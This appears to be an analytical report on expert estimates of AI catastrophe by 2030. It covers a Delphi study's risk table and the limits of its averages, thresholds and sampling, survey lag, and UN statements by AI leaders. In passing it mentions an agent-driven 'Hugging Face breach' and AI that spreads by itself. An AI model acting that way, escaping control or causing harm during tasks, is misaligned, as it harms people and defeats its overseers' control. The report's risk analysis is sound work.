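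These are the five risks they rated most severe if governments and companies carry on as they are. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if both take practical, affordable precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
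| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means very little. The list includes risks from both sides of the dispute over near-term and long-term concerns. False information is already a daily problem, while AI that designs weapons or spreads by itself is mostly a future one.

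The study asked about a single period ending in 2030, so it cannot show whether experts would rank present dangers differently from later ones. In its second scenario, which assumed precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks, including two that are missing from the table, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. Precautions cut the estimate for competition by more than half, and those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons by over two-fifths. The participants therefore seem to think that ordinary precautions still reduce the risks, but not by enough. However, the organisers described the precautions in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

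Participants gave the most responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and less to the users and members of the public who are most exposed. One compared developers to social media platforms, calling them "the best point of intervention". Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would put much of the effort into defences downstream of developers.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

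The headline finding is that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If the catastrophes always happened together, the combined chance could be as low as about 22 per cent, the figure for the most likely risk. The organisers warn against adding the risks up, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

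The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. During a trial run, the organisers found that some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. A harm that costs $20 billion a year would still reach the new threshold in five years if an expert counted cumulative losses. Many small frauds could then qualify as a catastrophe alongside an engineered pandemic. Forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. The different definitions could account for most of the gap between the two sets of estimates.

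The figures are also averages, and the study found that experts differed sharply about the worst outcomes. If a fifth of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and the rest put it at 4 per cent, the average would be about 21 per cent, though no one on the panel gave that estimate. That average is almost exactly the study's figure for dangerous capabilities.

The organisers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them, about 20 per cent, completed the survey. Others volunteered. People who study AI risk and choose to spend three rounds rating it are probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Of the sample, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Earlier research has also found that subject experts give extreme events much higher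 probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the organisers say the bank had no influence over the data or the conclusions.

The organisers asked all participants for their three greatest concerns among all the risks, not only those in their own fields, and no risk attracted a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 24 per cent. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. The study is better evidence that specialists take a wide range of risks seriously than of how likely any one risk is.

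### Old answers in new publications

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, published the results of a survey it had conducted 21 months earlier, in December 2024. At the average pace of METR's time horizons, one doubling every four and a half months, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have grown about 25-fold in that time. The respondents had not seen the agents of 2026 or incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers thought when it was published. It is more useful as a baseline, because the summer's news cannot have influenced it.

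The Delphi study has a milder version of the same problem, because seven months passed between its last round and its publication. Official reports are also slow. Of the documents described here, only the UN panel's brief takes account of the breach, and the panel released it as an advance, unedited version.

### Public statements in September 2026

Public statements have the opposite fault, because they follow events within days. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before the UN Security Council. According to El Cronista's *UN*, both said that no state or company can manage the risks alone and supported international safeguards. Earlier that month, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had called for the industry to control its pace.

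*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions", and then point to a race as the reason for going faster. Eight days earlier, Bengio had told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and that at the extreme this could destroy humanity. The Straits Times carried the interview in *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, which also reports that President Donald Trump had dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes" on 14 September.

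Trump's reported remark includes no reason that anyone could check. Khlaaf's scepticism is more useful because she offers a rival explanation of the breach and a motive for the companies' language. If talk of uncontrollable AI advertises a powerful product, an executive's warning is weak evidence of danger. What a company gives up is better evidence than its statements. OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the release, which is hard to explain as marketing.

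Bengio also has an interest in the question, though not a commercial one. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a safer form of AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars the day after his AFP interview. This does not make him wrong, and he had been giving similar warnings for years, but it is a reason to judge his claims by the evidence he cites.

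Some critics complain that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But the experiments did not test how officials divide money or time, where a trade-off between the two concerns is more likely.

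### The same people in several places

These sources agree partly because they share contributors. Bengio reviewed the British paper of 2023, chaired the report of February 2026 and co-chairs the UN panel. Narayanan also reviewed the British paper and advised on the February report, so the overlap includes people who do not expect disaster. The Delphi study lists at least six writers of the February report as authors, including Malcolm Murray and Stephen Casper, and many of the study's authors came from its own expert panel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face reviewed drafts of the February report. The similar conclusions of these four documents are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the documents were independent.

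A frightening incident can also produce agreement, because people who had warned of something similar then get more attention than people who had not. At a conference in New York two days after the Security Council session, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI argued that the world had avoided a major catastrophe only by chance or because the agents' aims were so narrow, El Cronista reports. Moës also co-wrote the Delphi study, whose specialists had ranked dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks near the top in autumn 2025, well before the breach, so their concern was not a reaction to it. It is not known whether the breach has changed their estimates. The organisers suggest asking experts again as AI improves, and repeating the study with the same 272 people would show whether their views had changed, regardless of which experts journalists now call.
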